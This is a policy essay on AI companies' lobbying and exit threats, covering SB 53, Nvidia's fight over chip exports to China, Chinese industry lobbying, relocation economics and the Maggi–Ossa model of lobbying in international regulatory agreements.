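Support from the companies doesn't make these laws examples of regulatory capture. Both companies already published documents on how they handle severe risks, so complying takes them little extra work, and the laws may require less careful rivals to publish similar documents. That could benefit both the companies and the public. Meeting the test of capture would require showing that a better law was available and that the companies prevented it.

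There is some evidence of this in California, where the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after much of the industry had opposed it. SB 53, a later bill from the same legislator, Scott Wiener, required less. A company that endorses SB 53 may sincerely agree with it and still benefit from the stricter bill's defeat. The public lost something only if the stricter bill would have worked, which people who care a great deal about AI safety still dispute. I would call this influence with unproven harm to the public. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, so he may soon be writing a federal version of the law.

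### Nvidia and the sale of chips to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, and it loses sales with every restriction on exports to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. The administration relented in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

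In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. This time the government would take 25% of the sales revenue, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times. This gave the government a direct financial interest in the trade it was supposed to police.

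Congress, by contrast, had been considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that got it removed. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it. That figure comes from an opponent, but the removal is among the better-documented successes of AI industry lobbying in Congress. It happened while negotiators were settling the final text of a very large bill, and no member had to vote on the chip provision separately.

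#### The arguments for and against controls

Supporters of export controls say that advanced chips would help China build better AI, including for its military. They cite testimony that the controls have slowed Chinese progress on AI chips. Their argument doesn't require the controls to stop all smuggling, because most of the effect remains if smuggling gets China a tenth of the chips it would otherwise buy.

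Nvidia argues that shutting it out of China gives the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market, where Huawei can improve its chips and set standards that other countries adopt. Others who favour sales add that revenue from China pays for American research, and that smuggling shows how badly controls work. The Huawei argument is the most serious, but it depends on whether Huawei would otherwise lack customers. A Chinese government that wants its own chip industry could supply those customers even if Nvidia were free to sell. The smuggling argument is weaker, because it could equally support better enforcement.

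Some of Nvidia's technical claims now look less credible. Nvidia and others in an industry group had said that tracking exported chips was untested and might not be feasible. On November 30, 2026, with a tracking bill close to passage and Huang about to testify, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies abroad to install its software, which can report where the chips are. The technology may have improved since then, but a regulator who had relied on the industry's original claim would have given up on a rule that Nvidia now partly enforces itself.

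#### Does the H200 decision pass the test?

In this case a law defines the public interest, as Carpenter recommended. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm American security. The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or assemble H200 chips. A New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues summarise, found that some of these companies had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. This is decent evidence that the decision departed from the law's purpose. The harm may have been small, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026 and Nvidia says it has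 since stopped the sales.

Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump and used it to ask for this decision. Representative Gregory Meeks has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia for Trump's White House ballroom, which he says came months before the approval. The timing gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove that the gift was made in exchange for the approval.

Other factors could have led to the same decision. Trump wanted the revenue and could use chips as a concession in trade negotiations with China. He may also have believed the argument about Huawei, which some independent experts accept. And Nvidia didn't get approval to sell China all of its chips, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. I think Nvidia's lobbying probably affected the timing and terms of the decision and may have decided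 the outcome, but we can't establish from the public record that Trump would have refused without it.

Nvidia's influence on the enforcement of export rules deserves as much attention as its influence on the rules themselves. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. According to the Times, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. If the transfer delayed action, Nvidia benefited without any change to the export rules.

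#### How Nvidia lost ground

In late October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Huang had had an affair, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang says he never believed she was a spy. He resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's directors. On December 1 Huang told congressional investigators under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

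The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, before the scandal (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Committee support had not been enough to produce a law, but an analyst quoted in *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* (Hindustan Times) saw a clear increase in momentum after the scandal.

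By December 4 leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three measures into the defence bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in other countries' data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some means of tracking advanced chips after export.
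- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict the machines that make chips, and would direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies if negotiations fail.

None of the three is law yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so they have a good chance of becoming law, but the White House can still ask for changes.

The industry still has some influence. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing certain equipment in China. The current version lets them do so with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China this year. Eastland calls the softer wording a small win for the equipment makers. Allied governments also had reason to ask for it, and it is hard to say whether ASML or the Dutch government mattered more.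 Separating a company's influence from its government's would be much harder in a multinational body, where companies often make their case through their home governments.

The industry's record in Congress suggests that scandal and public attention can overcome heavy lobbying, at least for a time. But they are a poor basis for regulation, because a regulator can't count on a scandal in a chief executive's private life to correct its decisions.

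### Chinese companies and their government

A treaty on AI or compute would also have to cover China, where influence is much harder to trace. Chinese companies don't fund competing candidates in national elections, and they file no public lobbying reports like those in Washington. But when the political scientist Scott Kennedy interviewed companies and officials for *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), he found that steel, consumer electronics and software firms lobbied the central government, often directly. His research long predates the present AI industry, but it shows that Chinese companies don't only receive orders.

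The best-known possible case in AI is China's regulation of chatbots. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator published draft rules that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate and their systems' output was true. No developer of language models could have met that standard. The final rules, published in July, asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public. Companies and academics had criticised the draft, so lobbying is a reasonable explanation for the change. Another is that the ministries responsible for economic growth, which joined the regulator in issuing the final version, wanted a domestic AI industry. The change may also have been an improvement, because a requirement can be too strict, as a three-day reporting limit can be.

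The Chinese state has more ways to punish a company than the US government does. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. A Chinese executive who wants a rule changed has good reason to argue that the change would serve the government's goals.

Chinese companies also disagree about chips. Tencent and Alibaba want to buy Nvidia's, while Huawei gains when they can't. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had allowed its sale. This helped Huawei, but the government also wanted to depend less on American suppliers, and outsiders can't tell how much Huawei's lobbying mattered. In treaty talks, China's negotiators could similarly defend Huawei's interests without being lobbied.

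## Judging whether an AI company's threat to leave is credible

Governments outside China also protect companies that have not lobbied them. A minister who fears that an AI company will move abroad may soften a rule before the company asks for anything. Sometimes the company makes an exit threat, a warning that it will move or withdraw its products if the government adopts a rule. A multinational body could weaken such threats, because a company can't avoid a rule by moving to a country that has the same one.

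### Power without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in market economies. Companies decide where to invest and whom to hire, and a government can encourage them but usually can't order them. Voters blame governments for lost jobs, so officials want to keep companies content. If a rule makes a planned data centre unprofitable, the owner cancels it, and the country loses the jobs and tax revenue even if the owner didn't mean to punish anyone. With AI, governments also worry about their strategic position, since a country that loses its leading developer may have to rely on foreign systems.

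The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving it (exit) or by complaining and trying to change it (voice). Their complaints carry more weight if they could leave. An AI company that can move abroad has both options, while most of the people an AI rule protects have only voice.

A threat to leave can work even if the company would probably stay. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public $2 billion if the company stays, but if the company leaves, the country would lose $5 billion and the rule would have nobody to regulate. The government does better to drop the rule if it thinks the chance of departure is above about 29%. So a company can gain a great deal by seeming slightly more likely to leave than it is.

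The influence a company gains by threatening to leave does not fit the test for capture well, because an investigator may find no memo, private meeting or intent. A government that gives way may also be serving the public if the company's presence is worth more than the rule. The public loses when officials give up a good rule to keep a company that would have stayed anyway.

### What an AI company can move

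An AI company can withdraw a product in days but may need years to replace a data centre. The speeds below are rough, and only the range for data centres comes from published plans.

| What moves | Main cost | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Product availability | Lost sales | Days |
| Legal seat | Taxes, legal work and any approval the home state requires | Months |
| Model training | Renting enough chips elsewhere | Weeks if there is spare capacity, otherwise years |
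| Staff | New offices, higher pay and people who refuse to go | Months for a start-up, years for a large company |
| Data centres | Billions of dollars and a new power supply | About 18 months to five years |

A company can withdraw a product without moving anything. According to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*, Anthropic cut off all public access to its Fable model after the US government imposed export controls on it. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to suspend access for everyone to be sure of complying. Its home government caused that withdrawal, but a company could also choose to withdraw a product from a country whose rules it disliked.

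A company's legal seat often has little to do with where its employees work. OpenAI, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco. Moving the legal seat frees a company only from rules that depend on where that seat is.

Staff are harder to move because researchers can refuse to go. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers who stay could take a job at a rival nearby. Office leases are probably a smaller obstacle, though Bisnow, a property news site, reported that OpenAI had leased about 800,000 square feet.

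A company that left the United States would also move away from many of its investors and business partners. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 AI producers valued at more than $500 million, of which nearly 700 were in the United States and around 250 in China. Larger economies had more of these firms, as did economies that spent a greater share of their income on research or attracted more venture capital. These are correlations, and some of the venture capital may have come because the firms were already there.

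A 2025 dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute, lists companies' plans for data centres, including a 700-megawatt site near Atlanta for OpenAI and Microsoft, with about $13 billion of hardware, which the companies expected to have within 18 months. A Saudi project announced in early 2025 was due to have its first 300 megawatts in 2028, and a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi was planned for 2030. A company delayed by a move would fall behind rivals that were still building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would grow to about 3.5 times its starting level during an 18-month move.

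Developers can avoid some of this cost by renting computing power abroad, as Chinese companies have done. But the largest training runs need a great many chips in one place, and few places have enough. In May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, and China had 15%. By the end of that year, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that moved its training abroad might still rent from an American company.

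### When leaving pays

A seat-based rule, such as a licence for everyone who trains large models in a country, applies to a company because it is established or operates there. The company can escape the rule by moving and still sell to the same customers, so leaving pays if compliance costs more than relocation. A market-access rule applies to any company selling into a territory, wherever it is based. To escape it, the company has to give up its customers there, which pays only if compliance costs more than the profit from that market.

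Suppose that, over five years, compliance would cost a company $1 billion, relocation would cost $600 million, and the market would yield $4 billion in profit before compliance costs.

| Type of rule | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Seat-based rule | $1 billion | $600 million | Leave and save $400 million |
| Market-access rule | $1 billion | $4 billion | Comply and save $3 billion |

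An AI company's threat to leave is credible against a rule that applies only to companies based in the country, but not against one that applies to every company selling there, even if the compliance costs are the same. Moving its headquarters abroad would free the company from the first kind of rule, but to escape the second it would have to stop selling in that country.

The cost of leaving also depends on the destination's rules. If the new country had a similar rule that cost the company $500 million, moving would cost $1.1 billion in total and the company would stay. An official assessing a threat should ask where the company would go and what rules it would face there.

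A company might also leave a profitable market to persuade other governments to drop similar rules. In the invented case, withdrawing would cost $3 billion more than complying, which could be worthwhile if the rules dropped elsewhere would have cost the company more than that. So not every threat to quit a large market can be dismissed, although the company would be taking a large, certain loss for only a chance of influencing other governments.

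More often, a company can withhold one product and keep selling the rest. If a new feature would earn $50 million in a country but cost $80 million to make legal, withholding it makes sense even when the company's whole business there is worth billions.

Governments can respond by changing the type of rule. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a sequence in which a government regulates conduct on its own territory, some companies move that conduct elsewhere, and the government then extends its law abroad. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law gave it a stronger defence, and offered the resulting search service in Europe. Microsoft won a ruling that it did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, and Congress responded with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies store anywhere.

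The EU's AI Act mostly works as a market-access rule. A passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies the Act to providers established elsewhere if they intend their systems' output to be used in the EU. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues note that it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU. A company might therefore gain by moving its training abroad, though this would not free it from the rest of the Act.

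### Threats compared with conduct

OpenAI made its best-known exit threat in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Within days, he wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI still sells its products there.

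Altman's remark about leaving makes more sense as an attempt to influence the draft AI Act than as a plan to leave. Relocating would not have freed OpenAI from the Act while it still served European customers, and quitting the market would have given those customers to competitors. Altman had also told Reuters that he expected the draft to be "pulled back". The remark was not simply a bluff, though, because he had said that OpenAI would try to comply first.

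Companies have been more willing to withhold particular products than to leave a market. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta decided not to release their latest AI models in Europe, with Meta blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple later brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025. In a trade-group survey covered in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they had not. Some of the removed features may have been ones the rules were meant to stop.

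Companies do sometimes leave a country completely. Google and Meta left China rather than meet some of the government's requirements, and Lancieri and colleagues also list services the two companies have pulled from Spain, Australia and Canada. In Canada, Meta removed news from its platforms when a law would have made it pay publishers, but kept the platforms running. It gave up the part of its business the law applied to, roughly as the decision rule would predict.

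OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter California bill that came before SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. OpenAI could therefore have escaped the bill only by giving up the Californian market. The warning was more plausible for individual founders, who might choose another state because they disliked California's politics. Lancieri and colleagues say the companies successfully pressed the governor to veto the bill by invoking the innovation race, so even a weak threat to leave may have contributed. California passed SB 53 a year later without losing OpenAI or Anthropic, but that is little evidence of what a stricter law would have done.

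OpenAI's restructuring gave it a stronger reason to consider leaving. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* describes talks among executives about moving if the state obstructed the company's plan to become a for-profit business. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the plan. Saving the deal could justify even an expensive move, although the funding was not all profit and moving might not have ended the state's authority over the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI publicly denied that it planned to leave. In October 2025 California's attorney general agreed not to oppose a revised plan and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay. Either he thought OpenAI might really leave, or he wanted a promise that would require little of the company.

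#### Manus and the home state's veto

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore after an American venture capital firm invested in it. It also shed its operations in China and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal (Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*). By August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

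Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. One of its ministers said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may relocate (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* took China's order to mean that the government would control strategic technology developed in China wherever the company later put its headquarters. Founders who want to avoid this control may now start their companies abroad, which the Chinese government would find harder to prevent.

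Manus seems to have moved mainly for capital and customers, so its case doesn't show that AI safety rules drive companies out. But it does show that the decision rule leaves out an important constraint, because a company that expects to gain by leaving may still be unable to take its technology with it. The United States might also try to stop a leading developer from taking its chips and models abroad, and the controls on Fable suggest that it has some means of doing so.

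#### Data centres in the Gulf

The planned campus in Abu Dhabi is an expansion abroad by American companies, not a relocation. They are to operate it with the Emirati firm G42, both governments support it, and the companies are building far more at home. The campus also depends on chips that Washington can withhold through export controls. It could still make later threats to leave more credible, because a company with a working site in Abu Dhabi could move its training there more cheaply, without first waiting years for a building and a power supply.

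### Whether regulation moves companies or investment

Surveys and open letters mostly record intentions. In a survey published by KI-Verband, the German AI association, 16% of 113 European AI start-ups (about 18) said they were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The figure doesn't show how many did either. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) covers a letter from dozens of start-ups and investors warning that companies could leave Europe. The signatories wanted the EU to pause the Act, so they had good reason to stress that risk.

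An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides better evidence. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study that compared EU and US venture capital deals before and after GDPR enforcement began in May 2018, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. The monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year. Companies working with data and those raising money for the first time lost the most.

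EU investors did not significantly reduce their investment in EU companies, and the decline in American investment eased over time. American investors also began to join more deals led by Europeans, who knew the local rules. Two of the study's four researchers acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute. The study tracked investors and did not test whether established companies moved abroad.

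The GDPR covers companies outside Europe that serve people there, so moving the headquarters doesn't avoid it, yet investment in Europe still fell. An investor choosing between a new company in Berlin and one in Boston has no offices or staff to move, so even a modest compliance cost can change the choice. Regulation may therefore do more to deter companies from starting in a country than to drive out those already there. Governments could easily miss this effect if they focus on whether a famous company will leave.

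Some companies already in Europe may benefit from regulation. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the IMF, examines share prices around the proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster AI hiring had higher returns than others, and the effect was stronger for those that had experience complying with earlier rules. Investors seem to have expected these companies to cope better than their competitors. If so, threatening to leave would make little sense for them, because part of their value comes from their experience in Europe. However, share prices in 2021 reflect expectations about a draft, and the final Act differed from it.

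Neither study shows an established AI company moving because of an AI safety law. Such laws are recent and there are few leading developers, so there has been little to observe.

### The race to the bottom and the Brussels effect

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep companies. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the EU. As more companies came, bringing well-paid jobs and exports, Ireland had more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched some of what Ireland offered.

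The cost of moving limits how far this race can go. In the invented case, moving costs $600 million, so the company has no reason to leave over a seat-based rule that costs it up to $600 million more than the neighbour's rule. If the neighbour has no rule, the country would have to cut the cost of its own from $1 billion to $600 million, but it would not have to abolish it. Countries could weaken their rules much further for companies that are cheap to move, such as a start-up with 20 employees and rented chips.

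Governments may weaken their rules even when no company is about to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the belief that safety oversight slows AI development so much that countries must give up oversight to compete. One of its examples is OpenAI's warning that development will shift to countries with minimal oversight. Officials who accept this warning may drop a market-access rule even though no company could have escaped it by moving.

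A large market with strict rules can also raise standards elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Suppose a company would have to spend $300 million to build a separate version of its model for Europe, but only $100 million to apply European standards everywhere else. It will use the European standards worldwide, even where the law doesn't require them. Apple did something similar when it put USB-C charging ports on its new iPhones everywhere after the EU required them.

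The Brussels effect depends on customers being unable to leave easily. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that consumers are unlikely to leave the EU over an AI rule, but business customers might shift some activity abroad. A hedge fund, for instance, could trade in another country if European rules made a product too expensive.

It also depends on how hard it is to make a separate European version. Companies are likely to apply European requirements worldwide, which is known as the Brussels effect, when the requirements affect how a model is trained or tested, because training a second large model would be very expensive. Requirements on labels, complaint procedures and available features are less likely to spread, because a company can change these for European users alone.

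The evidence for AI is mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. This shows that foreign companies take notice of the Act, but they may apply it only to their European business. Other governments have mostly not copied it. Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, contrasts Norway, which is adopting the Act, with Switzerland, which prefers limited changes to its existing laws.

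*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) argues that the Act is too procedural and open-ended to spread in the way Bradford described, and that countries will instead learn from one another's experiments. Lancieri and colleagues also doubt that the Act will become a world standard, because governments see AI as a national security matter and want control over it. They expect rules to differ from place to place, with occasional cooperation between countries that share interests. That outcome seems more likely than a complete race to the bottom or worldwide European rules, but it would leave companies with other countries to move to.

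### Havens outside a treaty

A treaty could leave AI companies with fewer countries to move to. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends international harmonisation to reduce the risk that AI developers and cloud companies will move their businesses or computing work to countries with lower standards. It does not settle how to get enough countries to join.

Suppose every country with enough chips for the company in the invented case joined a treaty containing the $1 billion rule. The company could still move to a non-member for $600 million, but worse chips and delays there might cost it another $900 million. Leaving would then cost $1.5 billion, more than complying with the rule, so the company would stay. The treaty would work because its members control something the company needs. Forty member countries without chips, data centres or many customers would barely affect the company's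 choice.

A few countries control most of the supply of AI chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If a treaty included the United States and Taiwan, its members could therefore make it hard for a haven to get chips by refusing to supply it. China is the most plausible alternative supplier, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Some chips would still get through. The same page reports trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

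The United States also has most of the data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, although many don't do AI work. If the United States stayed out of a treaty, most leading developers would already be based in the largest haven and would not have to move. A company could also seek out a non-member country later, as a deep-sea mining company has done.

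Members without chips or sites could still use access to their customers as leverage. The EU and other large markets could bar models from companies that broke the treaty's rules, and in the invented case a company would comply rather than lose $4 billion. This would work for the safety of products on sale, but less well for a dangerous model that a company trained in a non-member country and used only internally, because the company would not be selling it and so would not need the members' permission.

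A treaty that closed regulatory havens would weaken companies' threats to leave, but companies would still stand to lose just as much from a rule. Without the option to leave, they would have only what Hirschman called "voice", and so more reason to lobby the governments negotiating the treaty.

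## Predicting whether international negotiation weakens or strengthens lobbying

How much AI companies could achieve by lobbying over a treaty depends largely on whether companies in other countries want the same thing. If American, Chinese and European developers all ask for a looser rule, their governments will enter the negotiation under the same pressure. If each country's developers want strict limits on everyone but themselves, their demands conflict and may partly cancel out.

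Economists have studied this problem in trade agreements, which once dealt mainly with tariffs but now often cover domestic rules, such as those on food safety and factory emissions.

### Rodrik's warning about trade agreements

Negotiations over tariffs tend to set companies against each other. When a country sets its steel tariff alone, its steelmakers lobby for a high one. Its aircraft makers want lower tariffs abroad, but their own government doesn't set them. In a negotiation, the government can offer to cut its steel tariff if other countries cut theirs on aircraft, so the aircraft makers have a reason to lobby against the steelmakers. Tariffs fall and consumers benefit, even if nobody lobbied on their behalf.

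The economist Dani Rodrik doubted that negotiating agreements about domestic rules would weaken lobbying. In *What Do Trade Agreements Really Do?* (2018), he warned that such agreements may strengthen other well-connected companies, such as international banks, drug makers and multinational firms. He thought an agreement could instead raise labour or environmental standards in many countries, but that economists should worry more about the possibility that it would move money to influential companies in the name of free trade.

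Rodrik's argument was informal and did not establish which kinds of agreement companies would distort. Giovanni Maggi and Ralph Ossa built a mathematical model to find out.

### What governments want in the Maggi–Ossa model

In *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (2020), Maggi and Ossa use two short formulas to describe a government under pressure from producers. They published a revised version of the model in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023), but the formulas below follow the 2020 paper.

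W = π + S − H

Ω = W + γπ

A country's true welfare (W) is producers' profits (π) plus consumer surplus (S, the amount buyers would have paid beyond the price) minus the harm the product does to the country's public (H). The government tries to maximise Ω, which gives profits an extra weight, γ, because of lobbying. When γ is 0, the government pursues welfare, and when γ is 1, it counts each dollar of profit as two. Consumers have no lobby in the model because, as Olson argued, they are too many and too scattered to organise.

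Most earlier models used the same formula to predict what governments would agree to and to evaluate the result, so they could not represent governments signing an agreement that they liked but that hurt the public. This model uses Ω to predict the agreement and W to evaluate it.

A government acting alone chooses the rule that maximises its own Ω, taking world prices and other countries' rules as given. Governments acting jointly choose their rules to maximise the sum of their Ωs, accounting for the effect on world prices. Those that gain from the agreement can compensate those that lose.

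#### Product standards

A product standard, such as a limit on car exhaust, is a rule on what companies may sell in a country, wherever they make it. Let e be the most pollution a country allows per car, so a higher e means a looser rule. Meeting the limit costs 1/e per car. Wherever they sell, carmakers receive the same world price, p, after that cost, so buyers in that country pay p + 1/e. The harm from pollution is a × e × d, where d is the number of cars people buy and a is how much each unit of pollution hurts them.

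Each country in the model is too small to affect p. If it loosens its limit, its own buyers pay less, but its carmakers still earn p per car and have no reason to lobby for the change. The government chooses

e = −σ/2 + √(σ²/4 + 1/a),

where σ is how strongly demand falls as the price rises. γ does not appear, so lobbying has no effect on product standards that countries set alone.

If many countries loosen their limits together, cars become cheaper for buyers, sales rise and p goes up, which benefits carmakers everywhere. They all want the negotiators to loosen the rule. This is co-lobbying, in which industries of different countries press a negotiation in the same direction. For identical countries, the joint choice is

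e = −σ/2 + √(σ²/4 + (1 + λσ)/a), with λ = (γ + aeσ)/(ε + σ).

ε is how strongly supply rises with the price, and λ is the value that the governments together place on a slightly higher p. A higher γ raises λ, which loosens the rule.

Some loosening is good for the public. When one group of countries relaxes its limits, the higher world price leads people elsewhere to buy fewer polluting cars. A country acting alone ignores this benefit to others and sets its limit too strictly. An agreement therefore improves welfare when lobbying is weak, but loosens the rules too much when lobbying is strong. If governments can also tax the harmful product, Maggi and Ossa find that each country would get the best outcome by acting alone, so an agreement under any lobbying pressure would make things worse.

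#### Process standards

A process standard is a rule on how companies may produce goods in a country, such as a limit on factory emissions. Let z be the dirtiest process the country allows. Cleaner production costs 1/z per unit, and this time the producers pay, because buyers can get the same goods elsewhere at the world price p. Producers therefore keep p − 1/z per unit. The harm to residents is b × z × y, where y is the amount produced and b is the harm per unit of pollution.

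A government acting alone chooses

z = −ε/2 + √(ε²/4 + (1 + γ)/b).

Here γ does appear, because a looser rule directly increases the profits of home producers. It also increases their output, which lowers the world price and hurts producers abroad. Every industry therefore wants loose rules at home and strict rules abroad, so in a negotiation the industries of different countries lobby in opposite directions (countervailing lobbying). For identical countries, the joint choice replaces 1 + γ with 1 + γ − λε, where λ is now (γ − bzε)/(ε + σ). When lobbying is strong, λ is positive and the agreement tightens the rules.

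The table shows the results when a, b, σ and ε are all 1. These values are invented, and they happen to make the joint choice the same for both kinds of standard. Higher numbers in the table mean looser rules, and the best rule for the public is 0.78.

| Lobbying weight γ | Product standard, set alone | Process standard, set alone | Either standard, set jointly | Effect of product agreement on welfare | Effect of process agreement on welfare |
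|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 | Better | Better |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Better | Worse |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Worse | No change |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.56 | 1.35 | Worse | Better |

With these values, an agreement on product standards harms the public when γ exceeds about 0.85. An agreement on process standards harms the public only when γ is between about 0.25 and 1.

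The middle range exists because governments that ignore lobbies set process standards too strictly when they act alone. Tightening a rule moves some production, and its pollution, to other countries. Moderate lobbying happens to correct this mistake. At γ = 0.39 each country reaches the best rule by itself, so an agreement can only move countries away from it. At γ = 3 the agreement is clearly worthwhile, though it leaves the rule far looser than the public would want. Countervailing lobbying weakens the companies' influence but doesn't remove it.

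Maggi and Ossa find that an agreement covering both kinds of standard moves them in opposite directions. When lobbying is strong, the agreement tightens process standards and loosens product standards. Whether the public gains depends on which causes more harm, making the product or using it.

#### Foreign ownership

Foreign ownership makes an agreement on process standards less useful when lobbying is strong. In the model, a government cares only about profits that go to its own citizens. If foreigners own half the country's factories, a strict rule costs its citizens half as much, so the government sets a stricter rule without any agreement.

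In the table's last row, half foreign ownership would tighten the process standard that countries set alone from 1.56 to 1.00. The joint standard would stay at 1.35, because the governments together still count all of the world's profits. The same agreement would now loosen the rules and harm the public, because countries would set better standards without it. When lobbying is very weak, Maggi and Ossa find the reverse, because foreign ownership then makes standards that were already too strict even stricter.

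### Three cases with two countries

To see how a negotiation can help or hurt, suppose two countries each have an AI industry and γ is 1, so each government counts profits twice.

Each country has a release rule, which requires safety tests before a model goes on sale there. If one country loosens its rule, producers in both countries gain 1, because both sell there, and the loosening country's public loses 3. Each country also has a training rule, which limits how developers may train models on its territory. If one country loosens that rule, its own producers gain 2, foreign producers lose 2 and its own public loses 1. The table shows the results for a country that loosens a rule.

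| Who loosens | Release rule: as the government counts it | Release rule: true welfare | Training rule: as the government counts it | Training rule: true welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| This country alone | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Both countries | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Neither government would loosen the release rule alone, because doing so would cause too much damage at home for too little profit. If they negotiate, each can offer the other's producers a more profitable market. Both governments then agree to loosen the rule because each counts a gain of 1, even though each country actually loses 1.

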